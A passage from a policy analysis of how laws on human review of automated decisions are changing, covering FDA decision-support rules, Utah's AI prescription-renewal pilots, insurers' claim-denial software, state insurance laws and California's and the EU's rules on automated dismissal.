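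Legal tradition better explains the starting points. American lawmakers worried about prejudiced loan officers, while the French commission of 1975 worried about officials who would defer to a computer. Human review is a natural remedy for such deference but a poor one for prejudice. Tradition has not determined what came later, though. Colorado has now adopted a right to human review that covers lending, and Britain has loosened the European rule it inherited.

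Cost explains less of the difference than it did in Britain and Brussels. Reopening a file takes a loan officer about as long in Ohio as in Austria. Who loses from a mistake depends on whether the software approved or refused the loan. The lender or insurer pays for a bad approval, and the FHA responded to that risk by ordering a human check. When software refuses a good borrower, most of the loss falls on her, and the lender loses only a little profit. Lenders therefore have their own reason to pay for human judgement on risky approvals, but rarely on refusals. A right to have a refusal reviewed depends on a legislature, and American campaigners concentrated on fighting discrimination instead.

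The fifty-year American record also doesn't belong in a base rate, either as a human review requirement that survived or as one that eroded, because applicants never had such a requirement. That leaves three cases from credit: a requirement that the EU created and has barely begun to apply, an older European rule that the CJEU extended in 2023, and the FHA's rule, which, if the dates are right, disappeared for about three years and then partly came back.

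## Recording what happened in medical devices and prescribing

Unlike American borrowers, who never had a federal right to a human reviewer, American patients have long had something close to one, because only licensed professionals may diagnose illness or prescribe drugs. Lawmakers wrote those rules to keep untrained people from practising, long before software was a concern. Regulators can let software act alone without a repeal of those rules. A device regulator can authorise a product that needs no human reader, and a licensing agency can agree not to enforce the usual rule against one company.

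### Software that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. In December 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. An exempt program must work from medical information such as test results and guidelines, and must not analyse images or signals. It must also advise a professional and let them "independently review the basis" for its recommendations (statutory wording quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*).

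A program that suggests an antibiotic could qualify if it shows the doctor the test results and guideline behind the suggestion. One that gives only a risk score from a model nobody can inspect probably could not, and its maker would need FDA authorisation.

The exemption gives software makers a reason to explain their recommendations, but it doesn't require doctors to read the explanations. It depends on what the maker intends the program to do, so a product could stay exempt even if doctors accepted every recommendation without reading the explanation. Only licensing and malpractice law would give them a reason to check.

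In 2022 the FDA took the position that a program giving one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, generally fell outside the exemption. It relaxed this position on 6 January 2026. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the agency will now use enforcement discretion for single recommendations where only one option is clinically appropriate, which means it doesn't intend to apply the device rules to them. The change probably makes automation bias more likely, because a doctor who is shown one antibiotic only has to agree with it, instead of choosing among five.

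The FDA kept its limit on software for urgent decisions because a doctor with seconds to act cannot independently review the software's output. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency moved this limit from one condition to another without changing its overall approach.

Lawyers disagree about how much the revision matters. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. They quote FDA commissioner Marty Makary as saying the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". British and EU officials gave similar reasons for loosening their rules.

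### Diabetic eye disease without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices any change in vision, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to detect this damage from photographs without a specialist reading them. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

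The trial behind the decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and 819 of them had complete results. The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people without it, a specificity of 90%.

The 65 people the software wrongly flagged would see a specialist, who could correct the mistake, but the 25 it missed would go home with a reassuring result that no specialist had checked. The design therefore keeps human review for positive results and drops it for negative ones. Patients who would otherwise have skipped the eye examination may still be better off with the software.

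The first authorisation also made later ones easier. The FDA created a new device category for IDx-DR, so makers of similar products could seek clearance by comparing their systems with one already on the market. Two competitors had done so by the end of 2022. The FDA did not have to reconsider the principle each time, and Congress never voted on it.

### Chest X-rays and mammograms

In 2022 the software company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, the approval needed to sell a medical device in the EU, for its ChestLink system. ChestLink reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Oxipit says a hospital first runs the system on old X-rays, then has radiologists check its reports on new ones, and only then lets it report by itself.

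A CE mark determines whether a hospital can buy the product, but not who has to read an X-ray. EU radiation protection law makes a medical practitioner responsible for each exposure, including the clinical evaluation of the result. A hospital might argue that a radiologist who sets up and monitors the software has met that responsibility, but a national regulator could reply that someone has to look at every image.

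American law is clearer on mammography, because federal quality rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. Physicians must read at least 960 every two years to stay qualified. Even if the FDA authorised software to read mammograms alone, a clinic would still need a physician until those rules changed.

Many European screening programmes use two readers for each mammogram. Replacing one reader with software would halve the human reading and still leave a person responsible for every case. The review score would stay the same, because it doesn't count reviewers.

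The eye and breast cases suggest that authorising a device removes the human reader most easily where no other rule specifies who must read the image.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah has gone furthest in letting software prescribe. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can adjust how an existing rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that to do this, the office needs the agreement of whichever agency regulates the field.

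The office and the state's licensing division used the power for Doctronic, a New York startup whose software renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Doctronic can issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The roughly 190 eligible drugs include antidepressants and blood thinners but no controlled substances.

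A patient proves her identity, photographs the label on her medicine, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests. The software checks the prescription against a national database, then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. A renewal costs $4, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors.

The agreement reduces human review in three stages:

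| Stage | Cases | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts of the first stage differ. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the figure as 250 patients, but Drug Topics (2026) gives 250 requests, and Medical Economics (2026) gives 250 renewals in each class of drug. The drug list has at least nine classes, so a per-class requirement would mean at least 2,250 prior reviews. The office can amend Doctronic's plan in writing, so the stricter per-class figure may reflect a later change.

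The law on prescribing has not changed. The licensing division promises not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice while the company keeps to the agreement. It makes a similar promise to any doctor who acts "solely by being the named prescriber". A doctor's name can therefore remain on a renewal that no doctor has read. A name alone would not count as meaningful involvement under the European, British or Colorado tests.

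The agreement lets patients ask for a doctor's review at any point in every stage, which is an important safeguard. Doctronic must also tell them that they are dealing with AI, so they know there is a review to ask for. A pharmacist with concerns can refer a renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors. Utah has thus planned a move from prior approval to review on request, much like Britain's, but for one company at a time.

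### What the first reviews found

Doctronic stayed in the first stage longer than one would expect from the figure of 250 patients. About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors were still checking every renewal. Matt Pavelle, one of the company's chief executives, described the arrangement as "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work".

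In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a doctor's newsletter, reports that the company has advertised the higher figure as its rate of agreement with doctors. This way of counting can only raise the software's agreement rate, because a second doctor could approve a renewal that the first had questioned, but apparently nobody rechecked the renewals that the first had approved. Still, in most of the questioned renewals, the first doctor had asked for information rather than found a danger.

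The Doctronic agreement sets no pass mark for judging whether 91% or 97% is good enough. Utah set a stricter test for Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic would fail that test with either figure, though psychiatric medicines may justify a higher standard.

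Even a perfect result over 250 cases would do little to rule out rare disasters. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm the patient, the chance that 250 cases include no such renewal is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. Over the 1,250 cases in the first two stages, it is still about 29%.

Agreement between doctors and software is also weaker evidence of a correct decision when both work from the same incomplete information. The reviewing doctors judged whether renewal was appropriate from what the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic cites a 2026 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found nothing in the public materials showing that the system had access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Patients taking levothyroxine for a thyroid condition need blood tests. If a patient forgets to mention an abnormal result, the software and the reviewer could agree on the wrong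 answer.

The software was also sometimes too cautious. It declined to renew in 28% of cases, and reviewing doctors thought 31% of those decisions were too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, the other chief executive, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The reviews may lead Doctronic to loosen its software at about the time the doctors stop checking its decisions beforehand.

Nonalgorithmic cites later, less favorable figures from an investigation that the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. The company says there have been no adverse events. Its own doctors produced the early results, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state.

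Utah has tightened the pilot in response to criticism. Slides from the State of Utah list the changes as outside validation of the data, better medical records, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months after launch, reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits, because officials had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

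### The licensing board's objection

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the doctors who oversee medical licences in Utah learned about the programme from the news. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme to be suspended immediately. The board argued that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may spend months or years on outdated treatment. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board in May.

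In its reply, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) pointed out that a doctor was approving every renewal and said the software would have to prove consistently safe before the second stage. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the office declined to suspend the pilot. The office later set up a joint working group with the board.

State officials also questioned whether ordinary renewals are as careful as the board implied. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes covering clinicians who work through queues of requests with little individual review of recent tests or changes in health, though it notes that precise national figures are scarce. If the description is accurate, human review of renewals had already weakened in practice, and Doctronic should be compared with clinicians working under these conditions.

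That defence doesn't fully answer the board's concern, because a renewal can also prompt a visit. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed by the time they return after six months. A system that only decides whether to renew a prescription can perform well and still remove a visit at which a doctor might have noticed something else.

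Responsibility is also harder to trace. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of Jaiswal and colleagues, Doctronic's terms deny a doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. The agreement with the state preserves patients' legal remedies and the company carries malpractice insurance, but an injured patient might struggle to use either.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

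By October 2026 Utah had four AI pilots in health care, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the experiment.

Nolla's pilot goes beyond renewals because its software can issue a first prescription for acne (ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026)), so no doctor will have already decided that the patient needs the drug. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the exemption at 12 months from the day Nolla opens the service and notifies the state. Utah took this step within ten months of the first pilot becoming public, without waiting for a full year of results.

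State officials justified the original programme by saying it could cut costs, prevent gaps in treatment and relieve overstretched rural doctors, according to Fortune (2026). Doctronic's application noted that all but five Utah counties had a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. It also cited the company's own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which Doctronic's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study is evidence of capability, but it tested urgent care, not long-term prescriptions.

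None of these arguments depends on patients having grown used to AI. Familiarity may matter more from now on, since Pavelle says repeat use is "off the charts". But people who return presumably liked the service, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about everyone else.

### Bills in Congress

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed to give the drug, and the FDA could treat prescribing software as a medical device. The exemption for decision support would not cover Doctronic's software once it acts alone, because no professional reviews the recommendation. But the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

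The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would remove much of this doubt. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe if the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The House sent the bill to committee. Unless both chambers pass it, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A similar bill that Schweikert introduced in 2023 did not become law.

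Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to Hooper Lundy. The bill is not specifically about prescribing.

Supporters of AI prescribing argue that licensing laws more than a century old should accommodate new technology, particularly where patients can't easily see a doctor. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, responded to the Utah pilot by warning of the risks of AI without physician input. It also reports critics' concerns about errors and misuse. Doctors have a financial interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, but that doesn't make their safety objections wrong.

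Some doctors would accept AI prescribing under stricter conditions. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that AI should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. For people like Bressman, the main question is what counts as an adequate test. A doctor trains for years and practises under a licence that a board can revoke, whereas Doctronic's first test was a few hundred renewals checked by its own staff.

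### States that restrict AI therapy

Other states have moved in the opposite direction on mental health. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions independently. Licensed professionals can use it for administrative work and, with safeguards, for some support tasks, but they must review and approve any treatment plan it produces. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

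Two months earlier, Nevada had banned companies from offering AI systems as providers of mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000, while letting professionals use AI for administrative tasks. In the same year, Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are not human, and it restricted how companies use and share what users tell the chatbots.

These laws fit poorly with the familiarity theory. By 2025 far more Americans had talked to a chatbot than had renewed a prescription through one, yet Illinois and Nevada imposed new limits on the more familiar product. Reports of chatbots giving harmful advice to distressed people probably had more influence than the amount of use. The laws may also have been easier to pass because few established companies would lose money.

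### Scoring a trial stage

These scores cover only the decisions that each rule affects most. An ordinary prescription in Utah scores 7. It gets 0 for coverage, because prescribing is one narrow kind of decision, but full marks for trigger, timing and enforcement. It gets 1 for quality, because a licensed prescriber must have authority but no rule forbids deferring to software.

| Case | Before | 5 December 2026 |
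|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision-support software | 0 | 0 |
| US diabetic eye photographs | 7 | 0 where a clinic uses authorised software |
| Normal chest X-rays in the EU | 7 | 7 or 0, disputed |
| US mammograms | 7 | 7 |
| Utah renewals through Doctronic | 7 | 7 in the first stage, 6 afterwards |
| AI therapy in Illinois | Unclear | 6 |

The decision-support exemption scores 0 because it never requires a doctor to review anything, and the 2026 change was to non-binding guidance. The score of 7 for eye photographs before 2018 is based on the assumption that state licensing laws reserved the diagnosis for a clinician. The chest X-ray score depends on whether national law requires a person to read each image.

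Doctronic loses only one point after the first stage, because patients can still ask for a doctor. A scorer who thought the arbitration clause made lawsuits unrealistic could take off another point. Illinois gets 1 for enforcement because clients cannot sue under its act. Its earlier score is unclear because the state's licensing laws were written for human therapists.

Utah and Oxipit both treat human review as a trial stage with a planned end. A regulator or hospital has people check the software until it has performed well enough, then reduces the checking for that product only. If this pattern is general, a forecaster who counts only repealed statutes will miss most of the weakening in medicine. The forecaster should instead count how many products enter, leave and return to a review stage.

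There are too few cases so far to give a base rate. IDx-DR had no review stage after launch because its trial took place before it reached the market. Doctronic spent at least seven months in a review stage that the signed agreement tied to 250 patients, so a stage with a planned end may finish late or not at all. Mammography has no such stage, and Illinois has created a requirement with no end date.

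Utah's exemptions also expire by default, unlike most legal changes. Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to 12 more. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November, so the state has presumably granted the extension. For the software to continue after the extension ends, Utah would need a new agreement or a change in the law, and recommending such changes is part of the AI office's job.

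## Recording new requirements for insurance denials and dismissals

Utah reduced human review of prescriptions one company at a time, but legislators added requirements in health insurance and in workplace discipline and dismissal while the use of AI was spreading. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by state insurance regulators in which 84% of 93 insurers used AI or machine learning. Among those selling individual major medical policies, 68% were using or exploring it for prior authorisation, the approval some treatments need before the insurer will pay.

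### How an insurer's software turns down a claim

An insurer can refuse to pay before a treatment, during a stay in a hospital or nursing home, or after the bill arrives. Software compares each request for payment with the insurer's criteria, such as a list of diagnoses that justify a blood test. If the request meets them, the insurer can approve it at once. If not, the software typically sends it to a doctor who works for the insurer and can deny it as medically unnecessary. The patient can appeal a denial.

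In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, had built a system called PXDX that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which would have taken 20 hours at that speed.

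All 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for more than 70 doctors. A rule that requires only a doctor's signature does not stop an insurer from saving that time.

Two Cigna members sued in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they argued that the company broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna said it used the technology to check coding. If the members are right, an existing requirement had weakened in practice.

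Appeals are a poor substitute for a careful first review. Members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the federal insurance programme for older people, appealed about one in five prior authorisation denials and won about 80% of those appeals. ProPublica reported that the chair of a House committee cited these figures when she demanded documents from the company. Out of every 100 denials, members appealed about 20, won about 16 and left about 80 unchallenged. Some of those 80 were presumably wrong, though probably a smaller share than among the appealed denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

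### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth, another large insurer, is about how much a prediction influenced its staff. Its nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that managers wanted clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the software projected. If that target applied to each patient, employees had almost no discretion, since 1% of a 20-day stay is about five hours. They had more if it applied to an average, because they could have let some patients stay longer by sending others home earlier.

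Patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the software to cut off care their doctors had recommended. The company denies this. A spokesperson said the tool is only a guide for planning care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

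The case is moving slowly. A judge let it continue, and in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents about its AI, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the patients can sue as a class. On 17 August the patients filed *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), opposing what they regard as a late attempt to add a defence. The company's documents may eventually show how often employees departed from the prediction, which would be better evidence than either side's description of the tool.

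### Who may refuse to pay

*AI health insurance laws*, by the industry group RISE, traces the recent state laws to federal rules for Medicare Advantage that took effect in 2024. Under those rules, plans must judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, and a clinician must review denials. For example, an insurer can't end a nursing-home stay just because similar patients usually go home after 17 days.

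California's SB 1120, passed in 2024, bars software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity and leaves the decision to a licensed clinician. California already reserved those denials for clinicians, so the act mainly confirmed that software couldn't take their place. Counting it as an entirely new requirement would exaggerate the trend toward requiring human review.

Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) lists six states that, by August 2025, required a physician or other qualified professional to conduct the final review before an insurer rejected a claim: Arizona, California, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska and North Dakota. Illinois belongs on the list too, because its rule, quoted by Digital Health Insights, allows only a "clinical peer" to deny care as medically unnecessary. Washington and Utah passed similar laws in 2026, bringing the total to at least nine states by 5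 December 2026, although Utah's law doesn't take effect until January 2027.

More states restrict insurers' AI in some way. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) includes Alabama's, which forbids coverage decisions made solely by AI. Some of these laws also explicitly permit insurers to automate. Georgia's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, authorises AI for automating tasks, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

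Small differences in wording would determine whether a doctor could still deny a claim in 1.2 seconds:

- Nebraska bars insurers' reviewers from basing relevant coverage decisions "solely" on an AI algorithm, as Mondaq explains. An insurer could argue that the doctor's approval was a second basis.
- Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 would require qualified people to review each determination but would let them rely on the AI's output, according to Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions*. A very quick review might comply.
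- Texas prohibits an automated system from making a denial "wholly or partly", the American Medical Association notes. The insurer would have to show that the software only helped with administration.
- Utah requires independent medical judgement and forbids sole reliance on anyone else's recommendation, including an AI's, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. A doctor who never opened the file would almost certainly break this rule.

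Utah's wording also avoids a gap in laws that regulate only AI. A program that only compares billing codes with a list may not count as AI, so an insurer could keep using something like PXDX under such a law.

In Medicare's own 2026 pilot, WISeR, as usually described, companies use AI to screen requests for selected treatments in six states, but here too only a licensed clinician may refuse one. The companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare, so they have a reason to keep those reviews short. Forecasters should check these terms against Medicare's documents before counting the pilot as a case where the human-review requirement survived.

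Insurers defend reviews in general as a way to control costs and prevent unnecessary care, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results*. Doctors say the reviews delay and deny care that patients need. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, sided with the insurers in October 2025 when he vetoed a bill that would have exempted certain hormone prescriptions from review. In his veto message, which appears in the California Senate's *Floor Session Agenda*, he said the exemption would probably raise premiums.

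That argument is weaker against a clinician requirement, which leaves the reviews in place and applies only to denials. Insurers can still let software approve everything that meets their criteria. But honest review of denials could be expensive, judging by the arithmetic for Cigna, and insurers would presumably pass some of the cost on to members.

Federal policy may threaten these laws more than insurers' objections do. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warns that a presidential order on AI could weaken enforcement and push states towards less meaningful reforms.

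### California's two bills on dismissal

In September 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, its first bill on automated discipline and dismissal, but Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. He signed a narrower bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. This table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) with the final act, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

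| | SB 7, vetoed | SB 947, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | Yes, for workers and job applicants | No |
| Reviewer's task | Review the output and any other relevant information | Corroborate the decision with the system's data or other information |
| If the reviewer finds the output wrong | No stated consequence | The employer may not use it |
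| Worker's access to data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Banned | Allowed |

In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" and to the ban on relying mainly on customer ratings. He did not object to the human reviewer, so the veto should not be counted as a defeat for human review. The second bill strengthened the reviewer's role.

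SB 947 lost other protections on its way through the legislature. In April, the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) analysed a version that applied even when software only assisted with a decision and that required an independent investigation. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue and replaced "worker" with "employee". Uber and Lyft had opposed the bill, and the final text probably does not protect drivers who work as independent contractors.

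### "Solely", "primarily" and corroboration

Suppose a conveyor belt jams in a warehouse and a worker's scanner sits idle for 50 minutes. The employer's software records the idle time, ranks him near the bottom of his shift and recommends dismissal.

If the software sends the dismissal letter itself, the employer has relied solely on it, which SB 947 forbids. If a manager adopts the recommendation because of the ranking, the employer has relied primarily on the software, and a person must corroborate the decision. If the manager was already dismissing the worker for a fight she witnessed, the ranking is a minor factor and the review duty doesn't apply. The act defines neither "solely" nor "primarily", so many cases that fall between the second and third examples will be open to dispute. Colorado's rules cover more of these cases because they presume that a score influenced any employer who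 looked at it.

In California, once the state shows that an employer used software to make a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. But the clause that shifts this burden mentions "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions and leaves out termination, apparently because of a drafting slip. An employer's lawyer could argue that the burden stays with the state in dismissal cases.

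Corroboration may require less than it seems to, because the reviewer can use the same data that produced the output. The scanner log would confirm that the worker was idle for 50 minutes, but the reviewer would learn about the jammed belt only by asking someone. SmarterArticles (2026), in *No Robo Bosses Act*, criticises the law for this reason, describing the human's job as checking a machine's homework with the machine's own numbers.

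*Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the law firm CDF Labor Law, tells employers they will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product and witness interviews. The act lists these only as information a reviewer may use, so employers who take this advice will do more than the text requires. A conscientious reviewer still has good grounds to reject the recommendation. The idle time was accurate but misleading as a measure of the worker's effort, and an employer may not use output that the reviewer finds "incomplete, or misleading".

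A dismissed employee receives a written notice stating that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output. She can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. The act does not give her a second review, and only the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and the state can also seek other remedies.

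### Employers' objections

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2025) called SB 7 a burden on employers of every size, even when they used low-risk tools. The Chamber also led the opposition to SB 947, warning that it would bring compliance costs and litigation and discourage tools that could reduce bias.

Legislators addressed some of this by narrowing the bill. Employers no longer have to give notice of every tool, and workers can't sue under the act. The remaining cost of review looks modest, since an hour of a manager's time costs little compared with replacing an employee.

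The objection about bias is harder to answer. Software might treat workers more evenly than a prejudiced manager, and SB 947 lets a manager protect favourites by declining to corroborate warnings against them. The act at least requires a reason connected with the evidence.

Supporters of SB 947, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis, cited a 2025 survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers. One in five of those managers let it make final decisions without human input, which would be 12% of all the managers surveyed. ResumeBuilder, a commercial careers site, produced the survey, so the figure is only a rough guide. If it is roughly right, the bill will require a real change at some workplaces.

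*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that no American state other than California bans employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has gone further for people who get work through apps. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers self-employed drivers and couriers as well as employees. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The Dutch regulator fined Uber over this kind of decision in August 2026. Workers can also request a review of important decisions. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. An employer who dismissed staff for disagreeing with the software too often would therefore have a legal problem in the EU, whereas SB 947 protects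 only the employees under review.

Countries had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and it isn't yet clear how many did. Szabová (2026) reported in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* that progress was still slow in August. The Czech government planned to bring key provisions into force on 1 January 2027, a month late. The consumer credit directive suggests that many countries were late, since 23 governments missed their first deadline for that one.

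In Germany, the debate has concentrated on who counts as an employee, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*, a commentary on the country's plans. Human review seems to be one of the less disputed parts of the directive, so the delays are less likely to reflect opposition to human review.

### Scoring the new rules

These scores treat the directive as if every country had copied it faithfully, and SB 7 as if it had become law.

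| Rule | Coverage | Trigger | Timing | Quality | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| California SB 1120 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Alabama's insurance law | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utah's insurance law | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| California SB 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| California SB 947 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Platform Work Directive | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

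Every rule scores 0 for coverage because it covers only one kind of decision, and 2 for timing because a person must act before the denial or dismissal takes effect. Most other states with a clinician requirement would probably score between 4 and 7, depending mainly on what they require of the reviewer. Utah gets full marks for quality because a doctor can hardly exercise independent medical judgement without the patient's details. A generous scorer could also raise SB 947's quality score to 2, since an employer must accept the reviewer's finding that an output is wrong.

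The two California bills get the same total even though SB 947 gives the reviewer more power. SB 947 also adds to the state's privacy regulations, which take effect six months earlier and which businesses can satisfy by offering an appeal after the decision. It therefore raises the timing score for a dismissed employee of a large business from 1 to 2.

### Whether scandals create requirements

The obvious explanation for these laws is that reporters exposed bad practices and legislators responded. The order of events partly supports it.

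| Exposure | What followed |
|---|---|
| 2018: an Amazon hiring tool that marked down women | SB 947 leaves out hiring |
| 2019: Amazon's automated warnings and dismissals | SB 947, seven years later |
| 2020: French drivers' complaint about Uber | Platform Work Directive, 2024 |
| 2023: Cigna and nH Predict | State insurance laws, 2024 to 2026 |
| 2024: renewed outrage over Britain's Post Office | Britain loosened its rule on automated decisions in 2025 |

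Insurance fits best, because most of the state laws followed the 2023 reports within three years. But Medicare proposed its rules in December 2022, before either investigation appeared, so the reports may have helped similar rules spread without inspiring the first ones. Much of the anger was also about denials in general. InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* describes the 2025 bills in the context of the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in late 2024, and several of those bills had nothing to do with AI.

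The Amazon case shows that a scandal can go years without leading to a legal requirement. In a 2018 letter, which The Verge published the following year, a lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon replied that supervisors could override it. One Baltimore warehouse with roughly 2,500 full-time workers dismissed about 300 for inefficiency in just over a year, SmarterArticles recounts. California did not require a human check on such dismissals until 2026. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill only a year earlier, and his objections suggest that he accepted the new one because its contents had changed, rather than because of a new scandal.

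Britain is the clearest counterexample. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over false shortfalls produced by its faulty Horizon accounting software, and a television drama made the case a national scandal in January 2024. Parliament overturned convictions that year, but in 2025 it made it easier for organisations to let software make decisions alone. The scandal involved people who trusted a computer too much, so a rule requiring human review would not obviously have prevented it.

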